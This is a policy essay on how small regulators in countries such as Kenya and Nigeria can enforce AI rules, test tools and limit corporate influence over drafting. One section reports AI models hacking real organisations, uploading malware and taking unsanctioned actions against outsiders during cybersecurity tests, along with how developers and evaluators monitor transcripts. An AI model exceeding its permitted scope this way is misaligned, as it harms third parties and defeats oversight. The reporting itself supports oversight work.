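Nigeria's copied regulation has a better enforcement record so far than Ecuador's 2021 statute. Nigeria used it, along with domestic competition and consumer law, to support its biggest penalty, $220 million, and Ecuador seems to have had no case of that size. But Ecuador's authority is only two years old and its market is far smaller. Its statute also follows European ideas, so both countries were enforcing largely imported law. Kenya has a copied text too, but its maximum fine would be negligible for Meta.

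Nigeria's settlement with Meta offers a better comparison, because it can be set against orders the same regulator issued to the same company in February. The data commission wrote those orders without Meta's agreement, and they set out what Meta had to stop doing. A Meta vice president signed the settlement after a month of negotiation, which makes it a rare documented case of co-drafting in this field. The settlement mostly repeats existing duties, in words that make a breach harder to prove.

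The strict orders might have achieved little if Meta had won in court or spent five years appealing, and the data commission may have accepted weak terms because it expected to lose. Still, the comparison shows that a company can get lenient wording after a strict law has passed, in a negotiation that consumer groups cannot see. A government that copies a strict statute could limit this by requiring its regulator to publish any proposed settlement and take comments before a court approves it.

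## What a small regulator can enforce against an AI developer

Nigeria's cases against Meta rested mostly on privacy policies and pop-ups that investigators could read for themselves. A case about an unsafe AI system usually needs evidence held by the system's user, supplier or developer, so a small agency can do much more at some stages of a case than at others.

### Four steps

| Step | What an AI case needs | What a small agency is likely to have |
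|---|---|---|
| Learning of a problem | Incident reports, complaints, logs of what the system did | A complaints address and the newspapers |
| Proving it | Logs, access to the model, people who can design and run a test | Screenshots and one or two technical staff |
| Ordering a change | Legal power, someone able to carry out the order, a way to check the result | Real power over local organisations, paper power over foreign ones |
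| Collecting a penalty | A local legal entity with money in the country | Access to the deployer's bank account, but often to nothing of the developer's |

Weakness at one step reduces the value of the others. Suppose an agency hears of 20 percent of serious failures, can prove half of those and collects half the fines it imposes. A company then pays for one failure in 20, so the $38,000 maximum fine in Kenya's AI Bill averages at most $1,900 per failure. Doubling the fine or hearing of twice as many failures would double that figure, but hearing of more failures can also help the agency stop more of them.

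### A triage tool in a Kenyan hospital

Suppose a public hospital in Kenya uses a tool that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and determines how soon a nurse should see them. A Nairobi startup sells the tool, which runs on a model that an American company operates abroad. The tool underrates 10 percent of urgent cases described in English and 20 percent of those described in Swahili.

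**Learning of the problem.** If 20 urgent patients arrive each day, half speaking English and half Swahili, the tool underrates the urgency of about one English speaker and two Swahili speakers a day. Staff could easily blame each error on bad luck. The hospital can see the pattern only if it saves the tool's ratings and compares them with what later happened to the patients. A regulator can require hospitals to save ratings before anything goes wrong, and storage is cheap. Without those records, the agency has to rely on complaints from nurses.

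A regulator could test whether the tool makes more errors in one language than in the other without seeing the model's source code. A clinician could write 200 descriptions of urgent patients, each in both languages, and run them through the tool. If the true error rates were 10 and 20 percent, the test would detect the difference about four times in five at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 15 minutes per description, the writing would take 50 hours.

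The test would not show whose fault the errors were. The American model may be weak in Swahili, or the startup may have given it poor instructions. If the developer sells access to the public, the agency can buy access and run the same descriptions without the startup's instructions. It should save the answers with their dates, because the developer may change the model before the case reaches court.

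**Ordering a change.** The agency could order the hospital to have a nurse check every Swahili case immediately, which would protect patients before anyone settled who was at fault. Banning the tool is riskier, because the hospital may have bought it to make up for a shortage of nurses, and no triage at all could be worse. The American company would be the hardest to direct. It might ignore an order to improve its Swahili, or block medical uses in Kenya altogether.

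The maximum fine would fall heavily on the startup, but Kenya might be unable to collect one from the American company. The company may have no Kenyan subsidiary, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce another state's fines. Kenya could require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. The agency could then send documents to the representative, but it would not necessarily have any assets to seize. It could therefore protect patients fairly well, but punish only the startup, which has less control over the model.

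### Laws that nobody locally asked for

An agency may fail to take even the steps that need few resources. Research on legal transplants, laws that one country takes from another, offers one explanation. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard argue in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001) that a law works when people find it useful enough to rely on. Those people then want courts and officials who can apply it, and lawyers improve it case by case. If the law makes little sense locally, people avoid it and nobody presses for better enforcement.

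Colombia copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. Japan first drafted its civil code on the French model, then switched to a mainly German one and adapted it to leave room for local custom.

Berkowitz and colleagues classified 49 countries, of which ten had developed their own formal legal systems and 39 had received them from abroad. They called 28 of the 39 "unreceptive" because these countries had not adapted the law and their people were not familiar with its principles. They then compared ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that governments would seize property or break contracts. Unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower after controlling for the type of law and OECD membership. Countries that had adapted the imported law, or whose people already knew its principles, did about as well as those that wrote their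 own.

This is weaker evidence about a single AI statute. The study covers whole legal systems, and most of these arrived in the nineteenth century, often through colonial rule, which could have damaged courts in many other ways. Settler colonies could count as receptive because migrants brought familiar law with them, but these colonies also differed from others in many ways besides law.

The explanation is still plausible, and it fits Nigeria, where privacy lawyers and advocacy groups were willing to use a copied data-protection law. Before copying a clause on medical AI, a drafter could ask who would file the first complaint. If the drafter can't think of a patients' group, doctors' union or rival company that would, the clause may go unused.

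### Offices that only look like regulators

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere and so hides the fact that its own does not work. Donors encourage this when they reward a new office or policy without checking what it does. In a separate piece, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock use the term "capability trap" for cases where governments keep receiving money and legitimacy without performing better, which removes the pressure to improve.

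New organisations can also fail because they are given too much work, a problem Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". Kenya's AI Bill gives the proposed Commissioner's office sixteen functions. With eight staff, it would have one person for every two functions.

International comparisons of AI policy could make mimicry more tempting. Prabhakar and colleagues score what governments provide on paper, and state that their scores do not estimate enforcement. A minister could still advertise a high score, and raising it by publishing another document costs less than raising it by hiring a tester.

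The theory is hard to test because an office with no completed cases may be a facade or may just be new. The two become easier to tell apart as an office ages. For example, the eastern Caribbean regulators who had collected no service-quality measurements were no longer new, since most of their countries had adopted the rules six years earlier. A donor could ask a young AI office for one completed test, such as the Swahili comparison, before paying for another strategy.

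Pritchett and colleagues accept copying for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines. For the same reason, a rule on saving a tool's ratings probably works well when copied, but a rule that depends on judging how much risk is acceptable in a hospital without enough nurses probably doesn't.

### What Nigerian lawyers expect

In *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026) asked Nigerian lawyers whether their country could regulate AI. They invited members of a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had joined the bar between 2005 and 2007, and 27 (about 7 percent) completed an online form between February and June 2024. Seven more lawyers, from finance, insurance, financial technology and multinational companies, joined a focus group that December.

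Their main worries were data breaches, bias and weak enforcement. One wrote, "You cannot regulate what you do not understand." Several doubted that foreign rules would work in Nigeria without adaptation. In the focus group, a lawyer at a financial-technology company said the company relied heavily on AI but had no formal policy on it. Another participant said fraud-detection tools sometimes blocked legitimate payments because nobody had adjusted them to local patterns. The group wanted human oversight and compulsory transparency reports, and some members thought partnerships with companies could help fill knowledge gaps.

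The respondents were a few lawyers, mostly corporate and urban, and those who cared about AI were probably more likely to reply. The sample has no regulators, so it shows only what some lawyers think the agencies can do. Okoro and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers, technologists and civil society are largely missing. The forms, which they call interviews, gave no chance to ask follow-up questions.

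The remark "It hasn't been customized for Nigeria's needs" appears twice in the evidence. It appears once among the form answers, as criticism of imported legal frameworks, and once as a quote from a focus-group member, who seems to have been describing her employer's internal AI policy.

All 27 lawyers replied before Nigeria penalised Meta and before the data-protection directive introduced testing duties, so some might be less pessimistic now.

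### Safety facts that only developers hold

Rich states also depend on developers for much of what they know about AI safety. In July 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company had reviewed its tests after its competitor OpenAI disclosed an incident. One Claude model had uploaded malware, which ran on 15 systems before the malware was removed.

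Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, but missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Preparing for outside review evidently helped the company find the incident before METR had read the transcripts.

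The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic reports finding no other case as severe. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 85 working years to review those 9.2 million. A small agency could also use AI to search the transcripts, but only if the developer handed them over.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn with a company's permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though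 it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible. But an official in Lusaka who reads the assessment gets the conclusion without most of the evidence needed to check it.

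The same access let METR question one of the company's judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

The whole assessment took about half a year of one person's time, which many small agencies could spare. Hiring someone with the right skills would be harder, and getting access to the developer would be harder still. METR had access by agreement, and a developer has less reason to make such an agreement with a country where it has few customers.

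### Relying on the UK's evaluators

Small medicines agencies save work by relying on larger agencies' assessments, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks like a natural equivalent for AI. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced models and that governments depend on the results.

AISI can find important faults. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, had acted against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took a couple of unsanctioned actions.

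AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the test itself exposed outsiders to harm. A small agency should be wary of copying that kind of test, but it can have a triage tool rate 200 invented patients without putting outsiders at risk.

An AISI evaluation is not an approval like the FDA's. The British trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute is not a regulator and does not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the science is too young for confident assurances of safety. The institute also cannot publish all its results, because they often contain sensitive material. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* promises channels for sharing information with international partners, but this gives Malawi or Laos no right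 to see a confidential result.

AISI also tests for different problems than a hospital regulator would. In 2024 its tests covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. A British test of whether a model can help a hacker would not show whether a cancer-diagnosis model works for African patients. Okoro and colleagues cite evidence that such models perform poorly for these patients when built on Western data, unless developers retrain them.

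A small state can still treat AISI's published warnings as a reason to act, for example by keeping a model out of government networks. But the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety, since AISI may not have tested for the problem or may have kept the result confidential. The institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so a ministry with one programmer could use it to run its own test cases in Swahili.

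A second foreign evaluator may add less independent checking than it seems to. METR is a partner of AISI, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and gets access to models from the large developers. If a company withheld something from METR, several governments might miss it.

### Levers that don't depend on the developer

**Government purchasing** is probably the strongest means of enforcement where the state runs most hospitals and schools. As Prabhakar and colleagues point out, procurement rules can make good practice a condition of selling to the state. A contract for the triage tool could require saved ratings, a test in Swahili and notice before the underlying model changes. If public hospitals pay the startup $150,000 a year, they could withhold a fifth, or $30,000, until the tool passes the test. That is nearly as much as the maximum fine in Kenya's bill, and the government can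 withhold it without going to court.

A startup can't wait for payment as easily as a large supplier can, so the test should come soon after delivery. The state must also be able to drop the supplier, which gets harder once it depends on the supplier's cloud.

**Duties on local deployers** give the agency someone it can enforce rules against. Okoro and colleagues mention that Nigeria's data regulator fined a large commercial bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024. But a hospital can't retrain an American model, so its duties should cover what it controls: keeping records, testing the tool in its patients' languages, letting nurses overrule it and reporting failures. The hospital should face a larger penalty for hiding a failure than for reporting one, or the agency will lose its best source of information.

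**Sector licences** already exist in most countries. A health ministry can make these duties a condition of running a hospital, and a central bank can do the same for lenders, often without a new statute. Their inspectors know the sector but may not know the technology. Nigeria's central bank introduced a scheme for testing new financial products in 2022, and Okoro and colleagues report criticism that it had no specific rules for AI risks. Sector licences also don't cover chatbots that people use at home, for example to ask about chest pain.

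A small regulator can use **consumer and competition law** against a chatbot's developer. If the developer advertises reliable medical answers in Swahili, a consumer agency can test that claim without access to the developer's systems. A competition agency could challenge contracts that forbid customers to publish their test results. Nigeria used both kinds of law against Meta. Countries with smaller markets could work together. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could share one set of Swahili test cases and publish the results jointly, which a developer would find harder to ignore than a complaint from one country.

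## Ways to use company expertise without handing over the text

Officials drafting an AI law need facts that only developers have, such as which events a system logs and how long a safety test takes. They can ask for those facts without accepting a company's proposed clauses. Governments have tried several ways of doing this, mostly in other fields, so there is more evidence on how these safeguards operate than on whether they would improve an AI law.

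### Recording who supplied which wording

Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, describes a "legislative footprint" as a document that lists when legislators had contact with outsiders, with whom and on what subject. A parliament can publish it as an annex to its report on a bill.

A ministry would do better to record, for each clause, the text an outsider proposed, the date it arrived and what officials changed, because a list of meetings doesn't show who supplied the wording. Nigeria's list of contributors to its AI strategy includes none of these details.

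Poland has one of the stronger rules. According to *Legislative Footprint in EU Member States*, a survey by the lobbyists' association AALEP, Polish ministries must publish all documents related to drafting a law, and lobbyists must declare which interest they are promoting. In another EU country, the note accompanying a bill should name the lobbyists its drafters consulted, but institutions ignore the rule because nobody checks. A rule that binds only ministries would also not cover bills from elsewhere, such as Kenya's AI Bill, which a senator introduced.

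Records of this kind can settle who wrote a text. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag compared amendments to the draft GDPR with position papers from Amazon and other companies and associations, and found passages that members of the European Parliament had copied word for word. This copying proves the highest degree of involvement, and LobbyPlag could detect it only because it had the lobbyists' papers.

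Disclosing who drafted a bill also helps when the drafter is local. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) credits the Robotics Society of Kenya with a 2023 bill that would set up a national society for robotics and AI and require licences for these technologies. Anyone who knows where the bill came from can ask whether the Robotics Society would gain from the licensing of its competitors.

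Logging 40 submissions at 20 minutes each would take a ministry less than two working days. Companies may fairly object to publishing test data that would help competitors, so the ministry could keep that data confidential while publishing every proposed clause.

Some influence would never appear in the log. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) classified 249 cases of industry influence and found that one of the most common kinds was the spread of narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". An official who has absorbed that idea may leave a duty out of the rules even if no company asked for its removal.

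### Limits on contact, from tobacco control

Birhane and colleagues suggest learning from tobacco control, where governments have binding rules on their dealings with industry. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention obliges its more than 180 parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests".

Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and should do so openly. They should declare their own interests and refuse gifts and payments. Under the same guidelines, governments should not accept laws or policies "drafted by or in collaboration with the tobacco industry".

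Several developing countries have used these rules:

- In the Philippines, the civil service commission and the health department issued a circular in 2010 that restricts contact for all officials. But a 2003 statute had already given the industry a seat on the committee overseeing tobacco regulation, and a circular can't remove it. Lencucha, Drope and Chavez found in 2015 that this committee made the health department's work harder.
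- Uganda wrote similar restrictions into its Tobacco Control Act of 2015. Officials outside the health ministry often thought the rules weren't their concern, as Male and colleagues reported in 2022 in a study titled with one official's words, *"That Is a Ministry of Health Thing"*.
- Kenya's regulations also limit contact. British American Tobacco challenged them, and the Supreme Court rejected its case in 2019.

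A wider 2017 review by Fooks and colleagues found that governments had implemented the guidelines unevenly. Article 5.3's effect on smoking is also hard to isolate, because governments usually adopted it alongside taxes, advertising bans and packet warnings. The cases are better evidence of how such rules fail. An AI ministry, for example, could refuse all private meetings while the investment ministry negotiated a data centre with the same company.

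The guidelines are based on the premise that the conflict between tobacco companies and public health is irreconcilable. A government can write a smoking ban without knowing much about how companies make cigarettes, and no test will make a cigarette safe. An AI regulator needs to know how AI systems work, and many of those systems are useful. If it shut developers out, it might write a requirement that no developer could meet.

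The procedural parts of Article 5.3 are worth copying without its premise. An AI ministry could require a written agenda and published notes for every meeting, refuse company-paid travel and seconded staff while drafting rules, and send companies its technical questions in writing.

Small countries need to take more care with rules on officials' later jobs. If a ministry barred its staff from working for a technology company for two years after leaving, good engineers might never join. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top AI researchers already move abroad. A shorter ban would deter fewer engineers, as would a rule that officials stop working on matters that affect a company as soon as they begin job talks with it.

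### Independent drafting help

A ministry that turns down a company's draft still needs somebody to write one. The African Legal Support Facility pays for lawyers to advise African governments, with money from the African Development Bank, which hosts it, and from donor governments. It has mostly worked on debt disputes and on contracts in fields such as mining and energy, where a government with a few lawyers faces a company with dozens, but it has also helped with legislation. It would probably have to look beyond the lawyers it usually hires to find AI specialists. An international law firm it hired might also have Google or Microsoft as a client, so the ministry should ask the firm to declare any such conflicts before work starts.

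The South Centre in Geneva is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, funded by members' contributions and project grants. It is best known for advice on trade and patents, including how governments can use the freedom that TRIPS leaves them. A government that receives a draft patent law from WIPO can ask the South Centre for a second opinion. The South Centre's staff have their own view and tend to favour weaker patent protection, but a ministry that hears both sides can see where they disagree. The South Centre has less of a record on AI safety.

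University law clinics are the cheapest option. In TradeLab, a network of clinics for trade and investment law, supervised students do free legal research for governments and small organisations. A similar clinic could spend a term comparing a company's proposal with the EU's AI Act, Brazil's bill and Nigeria's data-protection directive. Students can do that well, but they leave when the term ends, and few could defend a clause before a parliamentary committee.

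These helpers all have interests of their own, as did the foreign advisers on the Bangui Agreement. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes development agencies investing heavily in African digital governance while the United States and China compete for influence there. The drafting log should therefore cover donors, UN bodies, consultancies and universities on the same terms as companies, along with any AI tool that officials use to write clauses.

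Published evaluations of these services provide little evidence on whether a state ends up with safer rules. The services' main advantage over a company is that they don't sell the product being regulated, so their aims may be closer to the ministry's.

### Regional teams and advisory councils

Neighbouring states can share specialists whom none of them could afford alone, as medicines regulators have begun to do through the African Medicines Agency. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a draft AI strategy for the community was before ministers in November 2026. If each of the community's eight members lent one specialist, the shared team would be bigger than those in many national ministries. In the Pan African Review, Okolo argues that negotiating collectively would also give African states more leverage and stop them from undercutting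 each other's rules.

The drawbacks are delay, as with the eastern Caribbean's communications bill, and shared mistakes, as with the Bangui Agreement's patent clauses.

Regional bodies can also bring companies back into the process. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries (Brookings, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*), created an Africa AI Council with seven ministers and eight independent members. Smart Africa's board includes private-sector representatives alongside heads of state, according to a paid announcement on allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The ITU's new AI commission also has business members (Munga, *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, 2026). These bodies may give good advice, but a ministry shouldn't treat it as independent of industry.

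A separate body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, appeared in October 2026. According to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, it will advise governments on technology rules, public participation, local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy. Whitehead (2026) also describes its role as advisory in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa*. The Samawati Collective appears to be behind the council, whose members include the Kenyan investigative journalist John-Allan Namu.

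An advisory council can't block a clause or make a ministry answer its comments. It could still help a small ministry by commenting on drafts, particularly on languages and elections, which companies have little reason to raise. A ministry should find out who pays for the council before relying on it, as it would with any other adviser.

Two other projects might later supply technical help, but both are too new to have a record. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the Eswatini centre aims to reduce dependence on outside assessments. Kenya's plans for an African AI safety initiative gained momentum after talks between the Kenyan and French presidents, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

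Training for officials is further along. Judges, members of parliament and regulators from at least 13 African countries spent five and a half days in Accra discussing AI governance in October and November 2026, according to APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*. Two research and advocacy organisations and the African Union Commission convened the meeting. It gives officials an alternative to company-run courses, although a week of discussion won't teach them to test a model.

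### Paying other groups to comment

Economic theory gives a reason to fund a company's opponents. Krishna and Morgan showed in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) that a decision-maker gains nothing by consulting a second expert biased in the same direction as the first, but always gains from consulting one biased the other way. If Google and Microsoft both want a weaker testing duty, a government that has already heard from Google would learn little from Microsoft but could learn a lot from a patients' group.

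The experts in that model know all the facts, but a patients' group usually doesn't know how a triage tool works. A grant should therefore pay for some testing or technical advice as well as for writing a submission.

Canada and California already pay public-interest groups to take part in decisions about telecommunications and utilities, at the regulated companies' expense. California pays only groups that made a substantial contribution to the decision, which discourages empty submissions. But groups must cover their own expenses until the award arrives, which a small organisation may not be able to do. A ministry in a poorer country could pay half in advance. Five grants of $4,000 would total $20,000, a noticeable sum for a small ministry but less than the maximum fine in Kenya's AI Bill.

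African groups have asked for this kind of support. CIPESA (2025), which works on technology policy in eastern and southern Africa, joined Mozilla and others in calling for resources for participatory AI development and a meaningful public role in governing AI. Comments from such groups can fill gaps in draft rules. CIPESA noticed that Kenya's draft AI guidance left systems used in politics and elections out of its table of high-risk uses, with a general election due in 2027. It also raised the situation of Kenyans who label training data and moderate content. These workers see failures that a developer may prefer not to describe.

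Comments are of little use if they come too late. On 22 July 2024, the digital-rights group Pollicy, the Media Institute of Southern Africa and the researcher Kristophina Shilongo submitted an open letter to the African Union, asking for full participation when leaders discussed its AI strategy. The AU's Executive Council had endorsed the strategy a few days earlier. A published timetable would have prevented this problem, though more money might not have.

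### Clauses that reopen the law

A review clause makes a government re-examine a law after a set time. A sunset clause ends the law unless legislators renew it. Either lets a ministry use a company's knowledge now and correct the text later, when the ministry may have its own engineers.

Colorado passed the first US state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states soon followed, mostly to end government agencies that no longer justified their existence. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and attracted so much lobbying.

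A sunset clause is dangerous for a safety duty because a company that dislikes the duty only has to delay the renewal to make it lapse. A review clause that leaves the law in force is safer, but it still gives companies another chance to weaken the text, and they can send the same legal team every time. The trade promises described earlier could also give a government less freedom at the review than it had at the start.

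Even better-staffed governments neglect this work. The OECD found that Latvia reviews its rules only as the need arises, and requires reviews of some lower-level regulations but no primary laws. A small ministry should therefore limit the review to a few questions, such as how many incidents hospitals reported and how many systems failed a language test, and start collecting the answers on the day the law takes effect. Without such figures, the review will depend on whatever the companies submit.

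### Company money for local research

Chinasa Okolo, the researcher who wrote the Pan African Review's warning about corporate influence, still supports partnerships between African countries and companies or philanthropies, if governments proceed cautiously and put local priorities first. In *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence*, she explains that these partnerships are the main way to fund AI research reliably in many countries because government budgets are so small.

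She is sceptical about what companies expect in return. At a conference in Morocco, she raised the danger of corporate capture, and a panellist from an American semiconductor company responded by listing its projects in Africa. In her view, free computing power and training do not make up for lobbying against safeguards. She also finds little evidence that such programmes bring participants lasting benefits. Her preferred alternative, presented in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), is more exchange between developing countries.

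Her argument for partnership is convincing for research. Even organisations that study outside influence take company money, such as the Global Center on AI Governance, which lists a study of AI in Africa among its projects with Meta. Public donors are an alternative. Canada's IDRC, for example, supports AI labs in African public universities. But Okolo cites the recent instability at USAID as a warning about relying on aid, so a university that accepted only donor money could lose its lab after an election in another country.

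The argument doesn't extend to companies paying for the regulator. A company grant to a university lab can support research that many people will read and criticise, whereas a grant that trains the officials writing a testing rule affects a handful of people who have few other teachers. But one organisation may do both jobs, as Data Science Nigeria did. OpenAI started an academy at the University of Lagos in October 2025, so a ministry that asked the university for drafting help would also be dealing with OpenAI's partner. Excluding every such body could leave the ministry with nobody to ask. Requiring each adviser to declare its company grants from the past three years would at least let readers take them into account.

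### Three specialists and six months

A hypothetical ministry has three AI specialists and six months to draft a law. Together the specialists have 390 working days, or 195 if other duties take half their time. In the first week, a large developer offers the ministry a complete bill for free.

The ministry should choose the drafting log first. It needs no outside money or permission, and officials can't reconstruct it once people have forgotten who suggested what. It applies equally to the developer, donors and the ministry's own political allies. It also makes the other safeguards easier to enforce, because wording supplied by others is harder to pass off as the ministry's own work when the public file records it.

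The developer's bill should go into that file too. Before reading it closely, the specialists should write down the minimum duties they will accept, such as requiring deployers to save a system's outputs, developers to test it in the languages it is meant to be used in, and both to report serious failures quickly. Companies can then advise on how to meet those duties, but not on whether to have them. These minimum duties are close to the floor that worked best in the model of a biased adviser.

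The second choice should be the contact rules, which cost almost nothing. Under these rules, the specialists would send the same written questions to large developers, local startups and hospitals that use AI. If a multinational claims that a test takes six months and a Nairobi startup does it in two weeks, the ministry can ask the multinational to explain the difference.

An independent drafter comes third in importance, but the ministry should apply for one in the first week because approval may take months. If none arrives in time, the ministry could adapt the closest existing law and ask a university clinic to check the changes. Small grants for consumer and worker groups come next, if the finance ministry agrees. The review clause takes a day or two to write, and the ministry should include it whatever else happens. A regional team would be valuable for the later regulations but is unlikely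 to form within six months.

One way to divide the time is as follows.

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Log all contacts and proposals, and collect declarations of interest | 10 |
| Set minimum duties, send out questions and compare the answers | 35 |
| Write the bill with an outside drafter and check each clause | 65 |
| Publish the draft, hear from companies, users and workers, and revise it | 45 |
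| Plan the review and the records it will need | 5 |
| Reserve for delays | 35 |

These figures are guesses, and a real ministry would probably use up the reserve by the third month. If it had to cut something, it should reduce the number of duties in the bill before cutting the public comments. Three specialists can check five clauses properly, but if there were fifty, they would have to rely on someone else's judgment.
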